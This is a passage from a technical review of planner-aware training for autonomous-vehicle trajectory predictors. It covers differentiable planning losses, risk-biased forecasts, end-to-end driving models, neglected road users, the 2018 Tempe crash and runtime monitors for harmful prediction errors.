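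The cost has five terms: closeness to other road users, distance from the goal, distance from the lane centre, heading relative to the lane, and control effort. Only the closeness term depends on the forecasts.

Picking the cheapest candidate blocks the gradient. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the same candidate cheapest, so the slope is zero. During training, Karkus and colleagues therefore give each candidate $n$ a probability based on its cost $C_n$:

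$$p_n=\frac{e^{-\beta C_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\beta C_m}},\qquad L_{\text{plan}}=-\log p_* .$$

The star marks the candidate that is cheapest given the true futures, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour cheap candidates. The gradient now runs back from the loss to the probabilities, then to the costs, the collision term, the forecast position and finally the predictor's parameters. Up to the forecast position, the chain rule gives

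$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial\hat y}=\beta\left(\frac{\partial C_*}{\partial\hat y}-\sum_n p_n\frac{\partial C_n}{\partial\hat y}\right).$$

Training moves the forecast so that the right candidate becomes cheaper relative to the ones the planner wrongly favours.

Suppose A actually steps into the car's path, so the car should stop. Continuing costs $5\varphi(d)$, where $d$ is the distance from A's forecast position to the car's path and $\varphi$ is a Gaussian bump 2 m wide. Stopping costs 2, and $\beta=1$.

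| Forecast distance from the path | Cost of going on | Probability of going on | Pull towards the path (per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00004 |
| 6 m | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 3 m | 1.62 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 1 m | 4.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0 m | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0 |

At 3 m the gradient does its job. At 10 m the forecast is at its worst and the car is most likely to drive on, but the pull has vanished because the Gaussian is flat that far out. A squared-error loss would pull hardest there. (The weak pull at 1 m does little harm, since the planner already favours stopping.)

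The controller needs a different method. At its best control $u^*$, the slope of the cost with respect to the control is zero. It has to stay zero when the forecast moves slightly, and this condition determines how the control responds:

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial\hat y}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2C}{\partial u^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2C}{\partial u\,\partial\hat y}.$$

If the brakes are already at their limit, a small change in the forecast doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is again zero. Karkus and colleagues also skip the gradient when the controller fails to converge. No gradient reaches the part of the planner that generates the candidates.

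### What the planner's gradient taught the predictor

In tests on nuScenes, the predictor forecast one nearby vehicle's motion three seconds ahead in each scene, and the planner received everyone else's true future motion. Each row below averages five training runs. Regret is the final path's cost minus the cost with perfect forecasts, in hundredths of a cost unit.

| Training | ADE | NLL | Regret |
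|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast (planner ignores the vehicle) | | | 2.25 |
| Forecast loss only | 1.32 m | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Forecast loss, weighted by closeness | 1.34 m | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Forecast loss, weighted by planning sensitivity | 1.43 m | −1.06 | 0.48 |
| Planning and control losses only | 1.37 m | 8.01 | 0.38 |
| All three losses | 1.27 m | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Adding the planning and control losses cut regret by 39% compared with the forecast loss alone, well beyond the variation between runs. The advantage over sensitivity weighting is less certain, at 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.08. DiffStack clearly beat sensitivity weighting on the planning loss, but it was trained directly on that loss.

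Dropping the forecast loss did not make the plans worse and barely raised ADE, but it made the forecast uncertainty useless. The predictor's NLL of 8.01 means that it typically gave the recorded movements about 2,000 times less probability density than the ordinary predictor did. Karkus and colleagues explain that their cost ignores how widely each forecast spreads, so nothing in training kept the spread realistic. A planner that avoids every area a road user might plausibly enter, like the one Shah and colleagues tested, could not have relied on these forecasts.

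The team then let the system drive for ten seconds at a time among road users who repeated their recorded movements, which leaves out the dynamics gap. These costs are relative to ignoring the forecast vehicle, again in hundredths:

| Forecasts | Total | Collision | Lane keeping | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.87 | −8.21 | +8.91 | +0.18 |
| DiffStack | −4.37 | −8.20 | +4.84 | −0.99 |
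| True futures | −6.30 | −8.54 | +3.34 | −1.08 |

The collision costs are nearly the same for both predictors. DiffStack's whole advantage comes from staying closer to the lane and using the controls less. In one recorded scene, the ordinary predictor gave high probability to another vehicle entering the ego vehicle's lane, although this was unlikely, and the planner swerved. DiffStack gave more probability to reasonable paths, and the ego vehicle stayed in its lane. So there is decent evidence that planner gradients reduce needless manoeuvres, but these tests don't show that they prevent crashes.

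Another experiment shifted every forecast target by 1 m to imitate a mismatch between modules. Ordinary training on these targets led to worse plans than ignoring the vehicle. When the planning and control losses were added, the regret was 0.64, the same as for an ordinary predictor trained on correct targets.

An engineer who has to connect modules from different teams would welcome this. But a predictor that can correct a fault in its training data can also learn to cover for a fault in the planner, and DiffStack's planner has one. Its collision cost averages the squared distances $d_k^2$ over the forecast paths, weighted by their probabilities $\pi_k$, before applying the Gaussian:

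$$\varphi\Bigl(\sum_k\pi_k\,d_k^2\Bigr).$$

Here $\varphi$ takes the squared distance as its input. Suppose A is equally likely to be in the car's path or 6 m away from it. With the toy costs, going on has an expected cost of 2.5 at that moment and stopping costs 2, so the car should stop. The planner instead computes the cost of going on from the average squared distance, 18 m², gets 0.5, and drives on. To make it stop, the predictor must report at least an 80% chance that A is in the path. The forecast that gives the best plan is therefore false, and someone reading it would think that A was almost sure to cross.

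Improving the planner may help more than changing the forecasts. When Karkus and colleagues trained the system to imitate human drivers, the resulting change in the forecasts reduced the squared error of the ego vehicle's path by 0.024 m². In a separate test, learning the planner's cost weights reduced it by 0.06 m², from 0.38 to 0.32. They kept the relative weight on collisions fixed for safety.

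### Caution in the forecast or in the planner

The risk-biased forecasts of Nishimura and colleagues, which exaggerate danger on purpose, need a differentiable cost but no gradient through the planner. Training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary predictor that draws a random code $z$ and decodes it into a path, then freeze it.
2. For a given ego plan, sample many forecasts and calculate the average cost $r$ of the worst ones (the CVaR at the chosen risk level $\sigma$).
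3. Train a new encoder that receives the road user's past movements, the ego plan and $\sigma$. It outputs a shifted distribution of codes, $q_\psi(z)$, whose decoded paths have an average cost $\hat r$.

The new encoder minimises

$$a\,\rho(\hat r-r)+b\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q_\psi(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights and $p(z)$ is the original distribution of codes. The penalty $\rho$ is harsher on underestimates of risk than on large overestimates. The second term keeps the new forecasts as close to the ordinary ones as the first allows.

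The planner in the simulation used random search to minimise average cost. Biased forecasts had a significant advantage over a cautious planner when the planners drew fewer than 16 samples.

Because the decoder doesn't change, each biased forecast is still a path that the ordinary predictor could have produced, but the frequency of a path among the forecasts no longer indicates how likely it is. On Waymo recordings, the final error of the best of 16 forecasts rose from 3.8 m at $\sigma=0$ to 5.3 m at $\sigma=0.5$ and 10.1 m at $\sigma=0.95$.

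The forecasts are also specific to one ego plan. In the simulation, only a pedestrian who walked quickly got clear of the car, so at $\sigma=0.95$ the predictor mostly forecast slow walking. If the car had planned a different speed, the quick walker might have been in danger instead. The method also biases each road user's forecast separately. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it too pessimistic, because it ignores what people do to avoid a collision.

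More recent work moves the caution back into the planner. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples ten joint futures from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories step by step. A differentiable planner compares its path with all ten. At each of several moments, it penalises the worst 10% of safety-distance violations, which is the single worst violation when there are ten samples.

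The planner can still account for a rare danger only if it appears among the ten samples. If A has a 5% chance of crossing, most sets of ten from a calibrated predictor contain no crossing. When a crossing does appear, the planner treats it as seriously as one that is certain to happen. Risk-biased forecasts were meant to solve this sampling problem.

Meng and colleagues train the predictor alone for 80 of 100 rounds, then add the planner. The joint loss is

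$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+L_{\text{planning}}+L_{\text{cost}},$$

where $L_{\text{planning}}$ compares the ego vehicle's path with the human driver's, and $L_{\text{cost}}$ is the planner's own cost. That last term is a strange thing to train a predictor on. The planner calculates it from the forecasts, so as written, the predictor could lower it by forecasting everyone out of the car's way. The other two terms push against this. DiffStack avoids the problem by calculating the cost from the true futures.

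The gradient is also zero for any forecast outside the safety distance, because the penalty there is zero. Training uses one sampled future per scene, so the predictor never learns from the worst of several possible futures. Meng and colleagues still report safer and more comfortable driving than earlier joint methods, in tests where the surrounding traffic replays recordings. Removing the prediction module made safety and planning accuracy moderately worse.

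The accuracy term survives in some form in all of these methods:

| Method | What it needs from the planner | Accuracy term | Can people still read the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A utility for candidate plans | Kept | Yes, but they lose accuracy as $\alpha$ rises |
| Karkus and colleagues | A differentiable cost, planner and controller | Kept in the main version | Paths yes; the stated uncertainty only with the accuracy term |
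| Nishimura and colleagues | A differentiable cost | Used first, then replaced by closeness to the ordinary forecast | As warnings, not as probabilities |
| Meng and colleagues | A differentiable cost and planner | Kept | Yes, if the accuracy term outweighs the planner's cost |

*Integrating Decision-Making Into Differentiable Optimization Guided Learning for End-to-End Planning* (2024), another joint method, also trains its predictor on forecasts first and adds planning losses later. *MIND-Stack* (2025) sends control losses back through a complete differentiable system on a real vehicle platform, but these losses improve the vehicle's estimate of its own position, not its forecasts of other road users.

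### Forecasts inside end-to-end models

An end-to-end driving model is one network that turns sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle, so the planning loss can train every part of it without special mechanisms. It is less clear whether such a model still needs a separate forecasting loss. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, distinguishes extra tasks used only in training from extra outputs that the planner uses while driving. It calls extra tasks one of the main reasons modern systems work.

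Many models still forecast the motion of other road users. *GGDriver* (2026) describes UniAD, an influential early example, as a chain of detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, and lists VAD and SparseDrive among the models that made this chain more efficient. *SparseWorld* (2026) also forecasts motion, and its collision rate fell markedly when its training included a loss for safety-critical situations.

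Others narrow the forecast to what the plan needs. According to *GGDriver*, a model called iPad forecasts only the road users likely to collide with the ego vehicle. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) replaces detection and tracking with a question about each proposed ego path, namely how likely a collision is at each point along it. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{traj}}+L_{\text{score}}+2L_{\text{map}}+L_{\text{colli}},$$

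in which $L_{\text{colli}}$ covers these collision estimates. The model can't estimate them well without some idea of how others move, but it never has to state where anyone will go.

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has no forecasting loss. Its model proposes 64 ego paths and estimates how each would score on collisions, time to collision, progress and the other parts of PDMS. The training labels come from a program that knows the recorded futures of other road users, so those futures still shape the model, but only through the scores given to ego paths. The model reached a PDMS of 94.5, so a separate forecast isn't necessary for a high score on that benchmark. However, an engineer can see that the model rated a path as dangerous, but not how it expected other road users to move.

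*SV-WAM* (2026) trains its model to generate video of the future instead of separate forecasts. Switching off the video branch during driving did not change planning performance, so any benefit from predicting the future in this model must come from training.

Tests that remove extra losses give mixed results:

- In *PRIX* (2025), a model trained only on planning had a PDMS of 70.4. The first of several extra losses for understanding the scene raised it to 82.3.
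- *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) found a much smaller effect for a planner called TransFuser. It scored 83.6 with extra losses and 82.6 without them, on an extended version of PDMS. The extra losses mattered most when the model's visual features came from less effective training.
- In *MAP* (2025), switching off the outputs of some modules in an existing model barely affected its plans. But the paper's own model, which omits several modules to save memory, had a relatively high collision rate, and the paper suggests that it perceives other road users less accurately as a result.

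The first two tests concern losses for tasks about the present scene, such as detecting objects and labelling parts of the image, so they provide little evidence about forecasts. The third test switches off an output, which differs from never training it because the network may keep what it learned from that task.

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tests the question more directly by removing a module that passes information from the forecasts to the plan. Its planner became significantly worse without the module. This supports giving the planner access to forecasts, but removing the module also makes the network smaller, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasting loss.

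Sun and colleagues ran the cleanest test of tying that loss to planning. Giving extra weight to the most relevant road users slightly reduced collisions. The complete model also forecast more accurately than SparseDrive on the artificially dangerous scenes, with a minADE of 1.07 m against 1.12 m and a miss rate of 0.18 against 0.25.

Forecasting can also help planning because every recorded vehicle is an example of how to drive. Philion and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to train the planner behind PKL. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to an end-to-end model. In its ablation, merging the forecasting and planning outputs alone made the plans worse on nuScenes, which suggests that the two tasks should not be treated as identical. Performance improved once the model also converted each vehicle's surroundings to that vehicle's own point of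 view.

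## Road users that the current planner ignores

When a planner's behaviour determines which errors count in training, the predictor may get worse at forecasting the people whom that planner happens to ignore. The argument has four steps:

1. A predictor learns most about the road users who carry the most weight in its training.
2. The weights measure how much each road user changes what today's planner does in recorded situations.
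3. This change can be zero for someone who would matter to a different planner, in a different situation, or if the predictor made a second mistake at the same time.
4. The forecasts may therefore be worst for the people whom a later planner most needs to know about.

The toy scene shows that a dangerous road user can have zero weight. It is harder to show that zero weight makes the forecasts noticeably worse, and most replies to the argument address that step.

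### Masking and redundancy

The ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s when pedestrian A steps into its lane 25 m ahead, so it brakes at 2 m/s². Cyclist B also enters the lane, 50 m ahead. Stopping for B alone would take 1 m/s², but the toy planner responds only to the nearest road user in its lane, so it still brakes at 2 m/s². Pedestrian D also steps out, right beside A. The table shows the braking when the predictor wrongly predicts that some of these people will stay out of the lane.

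| Wrongly kept out of the lane | Braking with A and B | Braking with A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| B | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| A | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| A and B | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| A and D | n/a | 1 m/s² |
| A, B and D | n/a | 0 |

While the car brakes for A, an error about B alone doesn't change the braking, but errors about both A and B remove it. Counterfactual weights are computed by replacing one person's recorded path at a time and keeping everyone else's. If only A and B are in the lane and the forecasts wrongly keep people out of it, A's weight is 1 and B's is 0. Once D steps out too, everyone in the scene has a weight of 0, including A, although the car is braking for A and D. If the predictor misses both A and D and never corrects itself, the car brakes gently for B and hits A and D at 7 m/s (25 km/h).

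B is often masked only temporarily. Once A has crossed, a few seconds later in the same recording, B is the nearest road user and gets a positive weight. A and D are a harder case because they may cross together and mask each other the whole way.

Prediction errors for pedestrians near each other also tend to coincide. If the predictor misses each of two pedestrians 5% of the time and the errors are independent, it misses both 0.25% of the time. But if a parked van hides both, it could miss both close to 5% of the time.

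*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study of which road users influence a driver, describes the same problem with two pedestrians who block a car's path. It uses the example to criticize *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), which ranks road users by their effect on the plan. The objection applies to removing people from a full scene, but the 2019 paper also suggests comparing the plan for one road user alone with the plan for an empty road, which shows that each pedestrian affects the plan.

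Another option is to add the road users to an empty road one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one increases the car's braking. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

| Road user | Removed from the full scene | Added to an empty road | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Pedestrian D | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Cyclist B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
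| Car C, behind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a single road user to an empty road can also fail to reveal its importance. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the lane and the planner can steer around it on either side. If there is one car alongside, the planner chooses the other side, but if there is a car on each side, it has to stop. Removing either car from the full scene would reveal that car's importance, while adding it to an empty road would not. Averaging over every order in which road users could be added covers both cases, but computing the average exactly for 20 road users takes about a million planner runs, so in practice a developer would have to sample a few orders.

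For training, a fix that takes less computation is to use forecasts instead of recorded paths for the other road users as well. Suppose only A and D are in the lane. If the predictor misses D 5% of the time, an error about A changes the braking by 2 m/s² in those cases, so A's average weight is 0.1. If training neglects D until the predictor misses D half the time, A's average weight rises to 1. The weights then grow as the forecasts get worse, as a developer would want.

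### Neglect that sustains itself

Depending on how training weights each road user, a predictor that never forecasts a crossing might never learn from one. Suppose pedestrian A steps into the road in the recording, but every forecast keeps A on the kerb. Counterfactual weighting gives A a weight of 2, so training corrects the mistake unless A is masked.

Weights based on the slope of the planner's controls at the forecast position can't correct this error. While A's forecast position stays on the kerb, the toy planner's slope is zero, so A gets no weight and the error can persist indefinitely.

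Counterfactual weights have a smaller gap. If A waits in the recording and no sample has A stepping out, A's weight is zero. With a 1% chance of crossing and ten samples, this happens 90% of the time. It has little effect on training, because the scene could only have taught the predictor that A waits. If the predictor starts to forecast too many crossings, more samples will contain one, and scenes in which A waits will have nonzero weight again.

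Drawing more samples narrows the gap, but it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one crossing, and the planner has to run for each sample. A developer could instead add one forecast per person in which that person enters the lane at the worst plausible moment. Nearly everyone close to the road would then get some weight, so training would move back towards plain likelihood. The extra forecast would not change D's weight, because the car already brakes for A at the same spot.

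The loop can also arise while the car is driving. The system in *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* sends the most relevant road users to models that need more compute and the others to faster models that may be less accurate. Its ranking network uses forecasts from the previous planning cycle as part of its input. If a faster model predicts that A will stay on the kerb, that forecast could therefore help to keep A low in the ranking, and A would continue to get the faster model.

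The paper takes some precautions against this. Its training labels come from simulations that run the computationally intensive models on every road user, and the system can re-rank them all before each planning cycle. The paper also warns that ranking road users directly by the car's previous reactions could handle sudden changes in behaviour poorly.

### When the planner changes

McAllister and colleagues assume that the car will drive with the same controller that supplied the training weights. This may hold for one software release. Suppose the next version of the toy planner can steer around A into the neighbouring lane, where driver E is approaching from behind. The old planner never left its lane, so a forecast that E would drive past did not affect its driving in any recording.

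This is more serious than masking. Cyclist B has zero weight only in some scenes, so the predictor can learn about cyclists from the others. But the old planner gives zero weight to every example of a vehicle that comes up from behind in the next lane and stays there.

Huang and colleagues' predictor, TIP, did worse than an ordinary one under a different planner's utility, which is some evidence that changing the planner matters. TIP's loss included an accuracy term, so including one does not guarantee that forecasts will suit a new planner. But TIP adds a planning term to the loss instead of weighting road users, so the result may not apply to control-aware weights.

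A direct test would be to train one predictor with planner 1's weights, another with planner 2's and a third with plain likelihood, then run each with both planners. If neglect is a problem, the predictor trained with planner 1's weights should do worse than the one trained with plain likelihood when paired with planner 2. McAllister and colleagues used one planner throughout, so their experiment doesn't test this.

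A predictor can also learn to compensate for its planner's faults. In the earlier example, DiffStack's planner stops only if the predicted probability that A is in the path is at least 80%, although stopping is the better choice once that probability reaches about 40%.

Suppose the true chance is 30%, so driving on is right. A forecast of 70% also makes the faulty planner drive on, so a loss based only on the plan would not penalize it. Once engineers repair the planner, the same forecast will make the car stop unnecessarily. An accuracy loss would penalize the 70% forecast, but only weakly if the planning term is large.

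One solution is to base the weights on something that many planners share, which is why Ivanovic and Pavone use a planning cost. McAllister and colleagues describe another method, *Beelines*, which generates lane-based paths that any reasonable controller might follow and checks them for collisions with other road users. It would account for driver E because a car might change lanes.

A developer could also calculate weights with several planners and use the largest weight for each road user. This helps when a weakness is specific to one planner, but not when all of them share it. If every planner brakes only for the nearest person, A and D still get a weight of zero.

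### Influence through somebody else

Suppose a child on a scooter rolls into the next lane, and driver E swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to avoid the child. The ego vehicle has to brake because of the child. To find the child's weight, the counterfactual method keeps the child off the road but leaves E's recorded swerve in place. The ego vehicle still brakes for E, so the method gives the child a weight of zero.

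Giving the child a small weight does less harm if the predictor forecasts all road users jointly. E has a large weight, and the predictor can best forecast E's swerve by using information about the child. The predictor therefore gets plenty of training on how the child affects E, even though it may get little on forecasting the child's own movement. Removing the child from the predictor's input would be much worse, because E's swerve would then come without warning.

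Predictors don't learn such effects well even with ordinary training. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds of pedestrians, removed one person at a time and measured how far a chosen pedestrian's path shifted. They compared this true shift with the shift in six predictors' forecasts. The average error was 0.02–0.05 m when the removed person had almost no influence on the chosen pedestrian, 0.33–0.72 m when the influence was direct, and 0.35–0.72 m when it came only through someone else.

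In a closer analysis, one of the predictors, AutoBot, tended to underestimate people's influence, most severely when the influence was indirect. But its average errors for direct and indirect influence were nearly the same, so its main weakness seems to be in estimating influence of either kind. Indirect influence was also rare, with about one person exerting it for every two scenes of 13 people, and 2.6 per scene of 30 people in a denser set. Real traffic could differ a good deal from this simulation, in which people react only to those within their field of view.

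Rahimi and colleagues also used the simulated effects in training. They added a loss that trained the predictor to change its internal representation of the scene more when an influential person was removed than when an unimportant one was. On recordings of real pedestrians, a predictor trained with this extra loss and a quarter of the real data had an ADE of 0.516 m, compared with 0.517 m for ordinary training on all of it. Training on who influences whom can therefore improve forecasts without reducing anyone's share of the forecasting loss.

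### Whether a low weight makes forecasts worse

If a predictor is flexible enough, positive weights that depend only on past observations do not change its best forecast, however small they are. A weight of zero removes the example from the forecasting loss, so the predictor can forecast the road user in that example well only by generalising from others.

A predictor with limited capacity has to trade accuracy on some road users for accuracy on others. Suppose cyclists close to the ego vehicle's path drift into its lane 2% of the time, cyclists whom the current planner ignores do so 10% of the time, and the two groups are the same size. A small predictor that can't distinguish the groups must give both the same probability, and the best choice is the weighted average of the two rates.

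| Weight of nearby cyclists | Weight of ignored cyclists | Small predictor's forecast for both | Flexible predictor's forecast for ignored cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | Not determined by training |

When the ignored cyclists are given zero weight, the small predictor understates the danger from them by a factor of five. This doesn't affect the current planner, and the forecast for nearby cyclists is now exactly right. But a later planner that has to account for the other cyclists would be affected by the error.

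The second row shows the effect of a weight floor, a minimum weight for every road user like the one in planning-informed metrics and FocalAD. The forecast falls from 6% to 4.7%, a much smaller distortion. A floor of 0.1 barely helps this small predictor, but it is enough for the flexible predictor if training continues long enough.

Keeping an ordinary forecasting loss alongside the planning loss has a similar effect, because every road user then has some influence on training. Karkus and colleagues' results with DiffStack support this, since the forecasts' uncertainty estimates became useless only when they dropped the forecasting loss.

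Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that the effect of unequal positive weights may fade as large networks train, and modern predictors are large. The first step of the argument is therefore probably weak for a large predictor whose weights have a sensible positive minimum. It is strongest for a small predictor that must run quickly in the car, or for weights that are exactly zero across a whole class of situations. Counterfactual weights have no built-in minimum of this kind, but adding one would be simple.

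### Taking people out of the scene

Instead of giving a low weight to road users it classifies as irrelevant, a system can remove them entirely. Roelofs and colleagues tested how predictors respond to this. Five people watched each 20-second clip from the Waymo dataset and marked every road user who influenced the car's human driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one viewer marked them, because wrongly deleting a relevant road user was a worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant, and 24% of these had been marked by only one viewer.

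Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the other road users and asked several predictors to forecast the car's own path. The average minADE rose by only 2–8% because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. The average absolute change was 25–38% of the original minADE. Most scenes changed little, but in a small share of them the error changed by more than a metre. One predictor, MultiPath++, produced a better forecast in 43% of scenes.

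They suggest that the predictors may have learned accidental patterns, or that the training data may have included few such empty roads. Some predictors may also have used other vehicles to work out where the road was, since a few forecasts did not follow the road layout after the deletions. A road user who has no effect on the driver can therefore still be useful to the predictor.

Rahimi and colleagues object that the viewers judged each road user separately, while the test removed all those judged irrelevant at once. In their crowd simulation, the chosen pedestrian often behaved differently once more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed. Some of the prediction changes that Roelofs and colleagues counted as failures may therefore have been correct responses to a different scene. The viewers also weren't expected to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars,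 they needed to mark only the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle, even though braking by the first car could eventually make the ego vehicle stop.

In the benchmark, randomly deleting some stationary road users from the training scenes improved a predictor, reducing its minADE from 0.90 to 0.82 m and making it less sensitive to deletions in the test. The deletions varied each time and left most stationary road users in place, which is much safer than always removing the same kind of road user.

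In a second study of object criticality, *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance* (2024), Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested six detectors on ten nuScenes scenes. They again discarded the detections that their hand-written rules rated least critical, and gave the planner the rest. The mean and median PKL usually improved, and improved greatly for three detectors that had scored poorly. But the highest PKL in the test set, which comes from the single worst moment, increased for some detectors. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest that the filter removed too many objects in difficult scenes.

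They searched for the settings with the lowest PKL on the same ten scenes that they used for the results, so some improvement was likely even if the filter has little value. They also ran this search separately for the worst moment. Even with that advantage, for some detectors every setting they tried made the worst moment worse. A better average wouldn't make up for this, because a fleet of cars meets rare moments every day.

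A softer rule worked better. It set a higher confidence threshold for detections of uncritical objects and a lower one for critical objects, so a clearly visible object stayed in the scene even if it counted as unimportant under the rules. For the FCOS3D detector, the highest PKL fell from 99 to 62, while the median PKL rose from 0.99 to 1.15.

### The Tempe crash

Engineers can also hand-code assumptions about relevance into a system. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict her path correctly.

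The software assigned each object a typical goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle, the goal was usually to continue along its lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict that they would cross if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians and observed their movement. Whenever an object's class changed, however, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

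| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Next lane or static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

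At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at 20 m/s. It could have stopped in that distance with ordinary braking of 2.7 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². The system then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It was also designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it.

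The forecasts were only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with that braking turned on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

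The crash resembles the problem of ignored road users because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the rest of the system then depended on forecasts that were wrong for such a person. It isn't evidence against planner-aware training, which the NTSB report doesn't mention. Counterfactual weighting would probably have given a recorded crossing like hers a large weight, because a correct forecast would have made the car brake. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

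### Alarms while the car drives

If a predictor might neglect someone, the car can at least check its forecasts as events unfold. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that looks for errors which raise the planner's cost. The planner draws $M$ sample forecasts for each road user and calculates the cost of each. When the forecast moment arrives, the monitor compares the cost of the real situation with those samples, $\hat c_{(1)}\le\dots\le\hat c_{(M)}$. It raises an alarm if

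$$c_{\text{observed}}\ge\hat c_{(M-n)},$$

where $n$ sets how easily the alarm goes off. If a car unexpectedly turns away from the ego vehicle, the forecast was wrong, but the cost falls and there is no alarm.

The method comes with a guarantee. Call a cost abnormal if it lies in the top share $p$ of the costs that the predictor considered possible. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i},$$

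and the chance of missing an abnormal cost is at most 1 minus this sum. With 100 samples, $p=5\%$ and $n=1$, the two limits are 3.7% and 96.3%, so only one of them is useful at a time.

In practice, both error rates were much lower. Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan by hand and judged 3.5% of them harmful. At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other forecasts. A monitor that looked only for unlikely movements missed 24.5% and raised false alarms on 45.9%. Because harmful errors were rare, the better monitor would still produce about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones on this data. That would be too many false alarms if each one triggered emergency braking, but it might be acceptable if the car only slowed down or planned again.

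The monitor calculates costs for each road user separately, so cyclist B could set off an alarm even while the car brakes for A. But it raises an alarm only after the real cost has risen above the forecasts, which may be too late if A is already in the lane. It also can't detect errors about anything the planner's cost leaves out. The toy planner ignores traffic behind it, so no error about car C could trigger an alarm.

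The monitor can also search old recordings, where its lateness doesn't matter. On 3,890 forecasts from human driving, versions of the monitor flagged 5–6%, compared with 58.5% for the monitor that flags unlikely movements. In one flagged scene, the predictor forecast that a pedestrian would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car at a crosswalk. Before releasing a new planner, a developer could run its cost function over existing recordings in the same way to look for harmful prediction errors about people the old planner ignored.
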